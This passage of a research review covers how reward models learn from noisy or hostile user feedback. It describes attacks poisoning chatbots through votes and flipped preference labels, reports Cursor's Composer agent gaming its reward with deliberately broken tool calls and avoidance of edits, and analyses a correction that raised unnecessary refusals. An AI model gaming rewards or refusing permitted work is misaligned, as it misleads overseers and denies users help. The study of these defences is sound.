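Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each question has one true answer. Suppose a minority of careful users disagrees with the majority on 40% of questions. The method takes the majority's view as the truth, so it gives minority users an accuracy of 60% and a weight of 0.41. A majority user who carelessly errs 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, more than five times as much. The minority also loses influence on questions where the groups agree, because the method treats its members as poor raters on every question.

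In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested this with simulated raters, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority. Each rater sometimes labelled at random, and five raters judged each item. As the groups disagreed on more items, five standard methods, including Dawid and Skene's, kept recovering the majority's views but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's.

NUTMEG instead assumes one true label per group. It also assumes that raters give their own group's label when paying attention and otherwise follow a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. A rater therefore looks unreliable only if they often disagree with their own group. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's views with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of how often each rater paid attention correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar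 model that assumed a single true label.

NUTMEG needs many ratings per item when a group is small. With five ratings per item, it recovered 92% of the minority's labels when the minority made up 30% of raters. When the minority made up 10%, it recovered a smaller share even with 15 ratings per item. The developer also needs to know which group each rater belongs to, and demographic categories may be the wrong way to group them. On real ratings by people of known age, sex, race and education, NUTMEG improved predictions of what each group found polite but not of what it found offensive.

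The method is only worth using if the minority's votes are meaningful. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined labels that most annotators had rejected in two datasets, including one on sexism, and judged most to be valid opinions. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that weighting people by how well they match the majority can marginalise minority views more than a plain majority vote does.

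*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes an alternative, weighting annotators by how consistent their own answers are, for example when a question is repeated later or reworded. A sincere minority would score well, while someone answering at random would score badly. But a determined saboteur would also score well, and NUTMEG would treat a group of saboteurs who vote alike as a community with its own opinions. Votes can show that a group consistently disagrees but not why, so the developer needs other evidence to tell sincerity from sabotage, such as whether the accounts belong to real people and whether their claims are true.

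### SafetyMix and BlenderBot 3

Meta faced this problem in August 2022, when it put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for American adults. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each message and give a reason for a thumbs-down. Shuster, Xu and colleagues planned to train later versions on this feedback and expected some of it to come from careless or malicious users, whom they called trolls (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022).

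*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called SafetyMix, in which a small classifier had to learn from 200 examples to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The messages were real, but the users who labelled them were simulated, with about ten examples each. Half were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. Standard trolls reversed 80% of their labels, and lazy trolls labelled 80% at random. Other trolls either labelled everything safe, labelled everything unsafe, or reversed the labels of messages that were deliberately hard to classify. "Gaslight trolls" submitted only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognise, and labelled them safe.

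The defences relied on cross-validation. The researchers split the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. If a user called a message unsafe and the model put the chance of that at 90%, the label's trust score was 0.9. If the user called it safe, the score was 0.1. One defence removed individual labels that the model disagreed with, another removed users whose labels it disagreed with too often, and a third did both. A fourth combined the label's own score with the average for the same user's other labels:

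combined score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels.

Suppose α and the cut-off are both 0.5, and a label has a trust score of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the combined score is 0.75 and the label is kept, but if they average 0.2, the combined score is 0.40 and it is removed. The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong on clean test data, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally.

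| Treatment | No trolls | Standard | Lazy | Call everything safe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of trolls | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

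Removing both suspicious users and suspicious labels worked best against most trolls. Even perfect removal left an error of 8% with standard trolls, because it halved the data. Removing users alone did worse than removing labels alone, perhaps because it also discarded the correct labels that standard trolls gave to a fifth of their messages.

Every defence that removed or changed labels made the classifier worse when the users included gaslight trolls. The helpers had labelled only ordinary messages, so the data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised unsafe text. A model trained on such data learns that these messages are safe, so users who label them safe appear reliable. The combined score caught only 7% of these trolls' labels. Poor detection does not fully explain the failure, because removing suspicious users caught 63% of the trolls' labels without removing any of the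 helpers', and the error still rose to 38%.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, then examined how real users had behaved with BlenderBot 3. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and estimated that about 30% of users had behaved adversarially. To check users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, they paid crowdworkers to judge whether the chatbot's messages were good.

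| User's reaction to the message | Rated good, ordinary conversations | Rated good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 44.0% | 50.0% |

People who were hostile to the chatbot mostly gave sincere feedback about it. Compared with no reaction, their thumbs-up raised the odds that a message was good by a factor of only 1.3, versus 2.0 in ordinary conversations. Their thumbs-down was about as informative as anyone else's, so a developer who discarded all feedback from abusive conversations would lose many useful complaints.

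Crowdworkers approved of about half of the messages that users had marked down. The crowdworkers had not taken part in the conversations and may have missed what the users wanted, so their approval does not mean that half the complaints were wrong.

Xu and colleagues trained reward models on 94,428 thumbs ratings from users, on 22,928 labels from crowdworkers, and on both. They cleaned the user ratings by removing suspicious users with the SafetyMix method, and tested the models on messages that three crowdworkers had labeled the same way.

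| Training data | Good or bad | Safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' thumbs | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' thumbs, suspicious users removed | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and cleaned thumbs | 89.2% | 87.6% |

Removing suspicious users improved results by 1.3 percentage points, far less than in SafetyMix, where half the users were trolls who mostly lied. The first column favours the crowdworkers' labels because crowdworkers also created the test. Even so, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those labels improved results by only 0.4 points and made the model worse at recognising unsafe messages.

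Training a reward model can itself filter out some of the noise. Xu and colleagues found that training a smaller BlenderBot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes made its messages less like the ones experts had written. When they first trained a reward model on the same votes and used its labels instead, the resemblance improved slightly. A reward model learns patterns common to many votes, so it tends to filter out isolated mistakes but not mistakes that many users share.

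### When most of the raters are hostile

Cross-validation fails if trolls dominate. In SafetyMix, 60% of the labels were correct even when standard trolls made up half the users. If 90% of users had reversed 80% of their labels, only 28% of all labels would have been correct, and the model would have learned the trolls' labels and rejected the helpers.

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) found that a statistical model can cope with this situation if the trolls are consistent. The method, latent class analysis, is closely related to Dawid and Skene's. Several people label each message, and the model sorts the messages into two clusters by who gave which label, without using the text. Each user has a probability of saying "safe" in each cluster. A helper says "safe" in one and "unsafe" in the other, and a troll does the reverse.

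In the simulations, 50 users labelled 200 messages, with five users per message. In the most extreme setting, 90% of users were trolls. Diligent trolls reversed up to 95% of their labels, while lazy ones replaced the same share with random labels. Helpers made mistakes 5% of the time.

| | Diligent trolls | Lazy trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single label is correct | 14% | 57% |
| Chance that a majority of five is correct | about 2% | about 62% |

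Ilagan found that latent class analysis was highly accurate against the diligent trolls but inaccurate against the lazy ones, sometimes doing worse than a majority vote. The settings explain the difference. Diligent trolls make the majority wrong almost every time, so reversing the majority's answers gives nearly perfect labels. Lazy trolls leave the majority only slightly better than chance, with no pattern to reverse.

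It is impossible to tell from the votes alone which cluster is safe, because helpers and trolls would split the messages into the same two clusters with opposite labels. Ilagan assumed that the larger cluster was safe, because a decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time. A similar assumption might work for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings if most answers are good. It would be more reliable to have trusted annotators label a few dozen messages and use those labels to identify which cluster is which.

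The method needed about 20 labels per person in these simulations, more than most users would provide, and it would require people to read messages from one another's chats. It also assumes that trolls treat every message of a given class the same way, so a saboteur who votes honestly on most subjects and lies about one will look like a reliable user.

### One user's votes can change a model for everyone

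*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one hostile user can do much harm, since companies have often assumed that everyone else's votes will outweigh that user's. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and vote on the chatbot's replies, like any other user, and its votes favoured replies containing a chosen falsehood. The researchers mixed the attacker's feedback with ordinary feedback, trained a small open chatbot on both, and asked it questions without any of the attacker's prompts.

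The effect was measured by how often the model, given a true and a false statement, assigned the false one a higher probability.

| What the attacker promoted | Hostile records | Ordinary records | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | up to 65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Code with a security flaw | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

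The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only such scores would not have noticed the attack. Using five times as much ordinary feedback weakened the attack but did not stop it. This makes sense because the ordinary feedback was about other subjects, and votes on recipes and essays contain no evidence about an animal that only one user has mentioned.

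For the same reason, the methods above would offer little protection. Dawid and Skene's method and latent class analysis need other people to have judged the same replies, and cross-validation needs other records on the same subject. A cap on each user's influence would help more. With the earlier example's cap of 20, a thousand votes from one account would count as 20, and the attacker would need 50 accounts to restore the votes' full effect.

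The experiment probably overstates the danger to a large service. Hostile records made up 9% to 40% of the training data in the table, whereas one person's votes would be a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's feedback. The researchers used only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and it preferred the false news about a third of the time even before the attack. They also looked at open-ended answers in a revised version of the study and found a weaker effect. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already have filters that would catch such votes. They recommend auditing feedback and cleaning it before training, but did not test a defence.

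Other researchers have needed a much smaller amount of hostile data when they could edit the training set directly. According to *SAFER* (2025), one team planted hidden harmful behaviour by making 0.5% of the preference data hostile, and another manipulated a model by reversing 0.3% of the labels. *SAFER* adds that most such studies demonstrate weaknesses but don't develop ways to detect or repair them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) still describes a shortage of defences against deliberate attacks on stored preference data, and proposes training methods that tolerate a limited number of reversed labels.

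### Rewarding agreement between opposed groups

Instead of estimating who is reliable, a developer can look for approval from people who usually disagree. X does this in Community Notes, a system in which users write notes correcting misleading posts and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note publicly only if it does well under a model that predicts each rating as

rating = average rating + user's offset + note's offset + user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint.

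The first three terms are the same as in Koren's baseline predictor for films. The last term accounts for people liking notes that suit their side. The model infers viewpoints from the ratings alone, learning one number for each user and each note, and users who approve of the same notes end up with similar numbers. X then judges each note by its offset, which measures how helpful people find it after accounting for their viewpoints.

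Suppose the average rating is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of the people who rate two notes, 900 have a viewpoint of +1 and 100 have a viewpoint of −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Found helpful by the 900 | 85% | 95% |
| Found helpful by the 100 | 85% | 5% |
| Found helpful overall | 85% | 86% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0 | 0.45 |
| Note's offset | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Note B wins a simple vote because most of the voters came from one side. The model attributes Note B's popularity to its viewpoint and gives it an offset of only 0.10. X has long set the threshold at 0.40, which Note A passes. The example ignores differences in how generously users rate and the penalties X applies to large values. Those penalties are heavier for offsets than for viewpoints, so the model uses viewpoints to explain ratings where possible.

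The model effectively averages the two sides, so a note that 100% of one side and 70% of the other found helpful would have the same offset as Note A. This makes the offset less strict than "agreement across groups" suggests. A developer who wanted both sides to approve could instead use the lower of the two figures, which would be 85% for Note A and 70% for the other note.

To use the same idea for a reward model, a developer could split its prediction into similar parts:

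predicted log-odds of a thumbs-up = r(prompt, response) + user's offset + user's viewpoint × v(prompt, response).

A network would learn r and v from the text, and the developer would train the policy on r alone. A response would not need several raters, because the network could learn from other people's ratings of similar responses. A thousand votes from one account would have limited effect if nobody with a different viewpoint supported them. However, an attacker with many accounts could give them different voting histories and then have them all support the same falsehood.

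The method works for notes partly because both sides read the same text, whereas chatbot users each get their own answers. A chatbot can give a conservative user a conservative answer and a progressive user a progressive one, and get a thumbs-up from both. Unless conservatives sometimes rate progressive answers, the network has to predict their reactions without any examples. The company could collect such ratings by showing a sample of answers to people with different viewpoints.

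Critics of Community Notes object that agreement does not guarantee accuracy. If one side rejects a true claim, a note supporting it may never appear, and most proposed notes never reach the threshold for being shown. A misleading post can also spread while a note waits for raters from both sides. A single viewpoint scale mainly captures the largest division among raters, which in practice is often political. The scale does little to protect a small group that differs in some other way, such as people who use a chatbot through a screen reader.

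The method also cannot remove a bias that both sides share. If conservatives and progressives both enjoy flattery, a flattering answer will have a high r and a v near zero, and the model will treat it as broadly supported.

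## Discarding and relabelling feedback

Even careful, honest feedback can make a reward model less accurate if the developer misreads it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a script to rename photos, receives one in Python, and replies, "Can you do it in JavaScript?" This is a complaint if the user's first message asked for JavaScript, but if it named no language, the user may be happy with the Python script and want a second version.

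A developer can discard this record by giving it a weight of zero, or relabel it, perhaps from 0 to 1 after noticing that the first message named no language. Abstaining happens earlier, when the person or language model reading the message declines to label it, which leaves nothing to train on.

Each choice depends on a judgement about what the user meant. A developer who discards a message assumes that it contains no usable evidence about the script, and one who relabels it assumes that they understand it better than whoever labelled it first. Abstaining also changes the data. If satisfied users mostly move on to their next question while dissatisfied ones complain, dropping every unclear message leaves mostly complaints in the dataset.

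### Turning follow-up messages into labels

Peng and colleagues built WildReward, a reward model trained on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages, and it marked 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. They read 200 of the messages and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were unrelated new requests and the rest were follow-up questions about the response. Dropping the neutral messages at this stage would have left 17 negative messages for every positive one.

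They therefore widened the definition of positive feedback and sorted messages into five levels.

| Level | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is wrong." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral | "Okay, next question." | Dropped |
| Positive engagement | "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

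The labelling model had instructions to choose the neutral level unless the evidence was strong. Peng and colleagues then relabelled some neutral records as positive. They assumed that a user who had expressed approval within two turns of a neutral message on a similar topic had also liked the response in between. This added about 12,310 positive records, an increase of 29%. The assumption held in 18 of the 20 cases they checked, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. They dropped the remaining neutral records and trained on the other 186,000.

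These figures imply that about 29% of the final records were positive, compared with 6% of the non-neutral messages in the first sample. Some of the increase may come from an instruction that let the labelling model settle unclear cases by judging the quality of the response, marking a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection. Such labels record the labelling model's opinion rather than the user's, so part of WildReward's accuracy may not come from user feedback.

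The four levels used in training have an order but no obvious spacing. A correction is better than a rejection, but nobody knows whether the step between them is as large as the step from a correction to positive engagement. Ordinary regression on the numbers 1 to 4 would assume that it is. Ordinal regression avoids this by splitting each label into three yes-or-no questions: whether the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The model outputs a probability for each, and the loss is the sum of three cross-entropy losses:

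loss = −sum over k = 1, 2, 3 of [ s(k) × log P(level > k) + (1 − s(k)) × log(1 − P(level > k)) ],

where s(k) is 1 if the user's level was above k and 0 if it was not. Suppose the model gives a response probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

| User's reaction | s(1), s(2), s(3) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 0, 0, 0 | 3.44 |
| Correction | 1, 0, 0 | 1.24 |
| Positive engagement | 1, 1, 0 | 0.84 |
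| Satisfaction | 1, 1, 1 | 2.23 |

To score a response, Peng and colleagues add the three probabilities to 1. The result, 2.7 here, is the average level the model predicts. This treats the levels as equally spaced again, because each one adds 1 to the score. A developer who thought the step from correction to positive engagement mattered most could double the middle probability without retraining the model.

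WildReward did well on tests of factual correctness. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer often has the more attractive style, it chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On the more general RewardBench it scored 86.0%, well below the best score of 95.1%. Peng and colleagues also found that the same number of records gave a better model when they came from ten times as many users. When they used WildReward to train a Llama chatbot, its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model. Almost all of the gain disappeared when they trained the chatbot on responses it had generated before training began instead of responses from its current version.

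### Complaints about justified refusals

Users sometimes object when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had a language model search the complaints for refusals of harmful requests, such as those involving violence or illegal acts. It found about 572, or 0.3% of the dataset, and they corrected the labels. They then retrained a smaller WildReward three times, once without this correction, once without the extra positive records, and once without either. The table shows how often each version preferred the right response on two safety tests.

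| Training data | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the refusal correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the extra positive records | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Only 572 labels could have so much influence because refusals are rare. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found refusals in fewer than 1% of the WildChat responses they sampled. At that rate, the 186,000 records would contain fewer than 1,860 refusals, and the correction would have changed the labels of more than 30% of them.

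Peng and colleagues emphasise the gain in the first column and do not discuss the loss in the second. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, so neither score is informative alone. The correction raises the average of the two from 63% to 81%, but the model now prefers a refusal to a helpful answer for 28% of harmless requests, up from 3%. The correction seems to have raised the reward for refusals in general, including unnecessary ones.

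An average also gives harmful and harmless requests equal weight, although harmless ones are far more common. If 1% of requests were harmful, then out of 10,000 requests the correction would stop the reward model from preferring a harmful answer about 62 times and make it prefer an unnecessary refusal about 2,475 times, or about 40 for each harmful answer avoided. In practice there would be fewer unnecessary refusals, because a chatbot seldom writes a refusal to a harmless request for the reward model to prefer. Whether a ratio of 40 to 1 is acceptable depends on how dangerous the harmful answers are.

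The correction also applied only to complaints. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praise a chatbot for answering a request it should have refused, and that the prompts behind positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. A developer who corrects complaints about refusals, as Meta has also tried to do, should check positive feedback for this problem too.

### Abstaining when the verdict is unclear

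Polite users create a different problem, because they often thank an assistant that has failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied the effects of training a model on such reactions over weeks. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day, such as buying a product in a simulated shop, and trained each night on the attempts that seemed successful. A separate model judged each attempt from the simulated customer's reaction. It could rate the attempt 100, 80, 20 or 0, or return "null" to exclude it from training.

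Kongsilp trained the first version of this reader mainly on Peng and colleagues' dataset. It was over 90% confident that "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" was approval. The second version was trained on labels from a larger model and abstained on 70% of the reactions in a test. It still mistook polite thanks for success, and three of the five runs that used it collapsed after training on failed attempts on the first night.

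In that test, the second version had mistaken only 2.9% of negative reactions for positive ones. Even at that rate, failures can make up much of the training data when the model usually fails. Suppose the model fails at 900 tasks out of 1,000, and the reader approves 3% of the failures and 30% of the successes. The model will then train on 27 failures and 30 successes. Across 97 two-week runs in the simulated shop, a larger share of failures in the training data strongly predicted a worse final result, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

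The third version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed almost as well as runs trained on the true outcomes. They then declined slowly, although their training data stayed clean, and by day 60 they were no better than a model that judged its own work. A reader that abstains more often produces cleaner data but fewer examples, and Kongsilp attributes the decline to this shortage.

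Abstaining cannot help if users don't know whether they got what they wanted. In a second set of tasks, the simulated customers saw only the conversation, not the database that the assistant was supposed to change. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

### Whether follow-up messages are too noisy

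Researchers disagree about how much a chatbot can learn from users' follow-up messages. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of these messages, compared with the 18% that Peng and colleagues found. The definitions explain at least part of the gap, because Liu and colleagues counted rewording a request or asking for missing information as negative feedback. With their best prompt, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the feedback that people had marked, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

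Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a chatbot. For each response that had drawn a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote one replacement from the original prompt alone and another after also reading the complaint. They fine-tuned two small chatbots, using 20,000 replacements of a single type in each run. As a control, they also trained on replacements for randomly chosen responses. GPT-4 graded the chatbots' answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on WildBench, which has longer, more complicated requests from real users. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat.

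| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random responses, rewritten from the prompt | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Criticised responses, rewritten from the prompt | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Criticised responses, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench's short questions but worsened them on WildBench's long ones. With conversations from another collection, it again worsened both chatbots' results on WildBench but improved only one chatbot's results on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a chatbot trained to guess unstated wishes may follow instructions less closely.

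*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The vegan recipe is a better answer for that user, but a chatbot trained on it as the answer to the original prompt will learn to give vegan recipes to people who did not ask for them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each complaint would apply to everyone asking the same question. It classified 47.9% of the complaints as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these decisions. Liu and colleagues had no such filter, so a large share of their training examples may have suited the user who complained but not other people who asked the same question.

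Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is useful but that the usual evaluations fail to detect the benefit. They took 500 good answers to difficult prompts, made four faulty copies of each, for example by deleting an essential step or reversing a comparison in code, and generated a short complaint about each error. They also collected 1,000 real complaints that had passed their filter. Two models revised each answer with and without the complaint, and a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column covers only the cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the one made without it did not.

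| Reviser and data | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to overlook errors that a similarly capable model cannot find unaided. Revisions made without the complaint also changed style more than content, and the judge seemed to favour polish. Two earlier results fit this account. In *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 rewrote answers to suit preferences users had expressed. As a judge, GPT-4 did not reliably favour the rewritten answers until the researchers gave it those preferences as a checklist. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare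 their two types of replacement for one collection of chats. It scored the version written with the complaint higher in 19% of cases when given only the original prompt, and in 48% when also given the complaint.

The evidence from real complaints is weaker than the table suggests. Human reviewers often disagreed with Gemini about whether a real problem had been fixed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 for real problems and 0.81 for planted errors. Some of the "fixed" answers in the last two rows were probably no better than the alternatives, so the judge may have been right to reject them. Gemini also counted a real problem as fixed if the revision followed the complaint, which favours a reviser that has read the complaint. The planted errors avoid both difficulties, and there the judge still failed to choose the only correct revision in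 45% of cases for the stronger reviser.

Biased judges do not fully explain the losses that Liu and colleagues found, because the same GPT-4 judge recorded gains on MT-Bench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they did not train a model. In training, the repaired answer becomes an example for every similar prompt, so the benefit depends on whether other users would have made the same complaint.

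### When the policy affects which records survive

Discarding is riskier if the policy can influence which records the developer discards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an example from Cursor, the code editor company. Cursor trains Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands for programmers, on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never earned a negative reward.

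If a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets −1, an honest attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success gets 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A discarded record, such as one with a broken tool call, has no effect on training, which amounts to a reward of 0. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the negative rewards make honest attempts at hard tasks like this one less probable. The probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so broken tool calls become more probable even though they were never rewarded.

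Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples, but the penalty has to be large enough. If a genuine attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is 2p − 1, so breaking the call is better whenever 2p − 1 is less than −c, where c is the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, Composer would still do better by breaking the call on any task with less than a 25% chance of success, whereas with a penalty of 1 it never would.

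Other developers have had mixed experiences with discarding failed attempts. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes dropping the penalty for answers that exceeded the length limit, on the theory that good reasoning should not be penalised for its length. Overlong answers became more common, and restoring the penalty helped reduce repetition. *VeriGraph* (2026) excludes invalid attempts from training so that the policy does not imitate its own malformed output early in training. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) excludes answers cut off by a length limit from the updates but counts malformed tool calls as failures, because smaller models had collapsed into producing them after about 40 training steps.

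A subtler problem arose because part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall sharply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this while monitoring the system and changed the reward to stop it, though they do not give the new formula. A fixed penalty suits broken tool calls, but a question is sometimes the best response, and penalising it would encourage guessing. A developer could instead reward the question according to how well the next edit turns out.

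Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. Discarding the conversations in which the cheating occurs weakens this protection. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by dropping every chat that ends after one reply, which would remove the penalty for answers so bad that users leave. Leaving vague reactions unlabelled has a similar risk, because a policy that is likely to be wrong could avoid a bad label by giving a vague answer that draws a vague reply.

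Cursor's method seems to have worked overall. In a live comparison involving Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These measures may overlap with the signals Cursor used as rewards. If so, the results partly show that training increased the rewards it was optimizing.

### Removing or reversing doubtful labels

A developer who doubts a preference pair can remove it or reverse its label. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets. Some methods flag a pair if a language model disagrees with its label. Others use reward models, either eight trained on the dataset or a committee of six public ones. The rest select data by features such as prompt complexity. Yeh and Li trained a chatbot with DPO on each cleaned dataset and had a separate reward model score its answers. The table shows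 average scores for some of the methods.

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of the committee disagrees | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse if most of the committee disagrees | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if the whole committee disagrees | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
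| Remove if a language model disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse if a language model disagrees | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Only one of the 13 methods, removing pairs by majority vote, improved the score on all four datasets. Reversing the same pairs raised the score on one dataset and halved it on another.

To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Neither response was good, so no label could be right. Suppose that of 100 flagged pairs, 30 have the wrong label, 35 have the right one and 35 have no better response. Reversing all the labels produces 30 right labels and 35 wrong ones, which is worse than leaving them alone.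 Removing the pairs eliminates the errors but also discards the 35 right labels.

Reversing a label makes sense only if the developer has strong evidence that it is backwards, for example because the user who gave it is wrong nine times out of ten. Peng and colleagues had such evidence for the 572 complaints because they had a model check for one specific error.

Removal by unanimous vote nearly halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, which is hard to explain. Any pair that the whole committee disputes is also disputed by a majority, so this method should be a milder version of the best one. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from chance variation between training runs.

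The best amount to remove also varied. Yeh and Li tried removing between 10% and 40% of the pairs with two of the methods, and reported that removing 20% to 30% worked best. On UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, the score fell steadily as one of these methods removed more pairs. Majority-vote removal also usually helped with other base models and training algorithms, but with one algorithm the score on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.92 to 4.31.

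These results may not carry over to user feedback, because the datasets contain judgements by annotators and AI models. Nobody knows which of these labels are wrong, so Yeh and Li could not count how many good ones each method removed. Using a reward model to score the chatbots may also favour methods that clean data with reward models. Like removing whole users, filtering with a committee can discard good labels along with bad ones. A committee is likely to reject feedback in which users noticed something that current models miss, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider the most valuable kind.

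### Learning from the text itself

Reducing a complaint to a label discards most of its content. In the experiment with planted errors, complaints that explained the solution raised the share of errors that Qwen3-8B fixed by about 32 percentage points. Complaints that only identified the problem raised it by 17 points, and those that only said the answer was wrong raised it by 10. A negative label carries roughly as much information as this last kind of complaint.

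Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train the chatbot on the text of the follow-up, with no labels or reward model. The method relies on the chatbot's ability to improve its answer once it has read a complaint. It calculates the probability of each word in the original response twice, first as normal and then with the user's next message added to the prompt:

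advantage of a word = log( probability with the follow-up / probability without it ).

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. For example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that the answer should have been one word. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.85 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.03. The advantages are +0.06 and −3.0, so training discourages the unwanted addition but not the answer, whereas a negative label for the whole response would have discouraged both.

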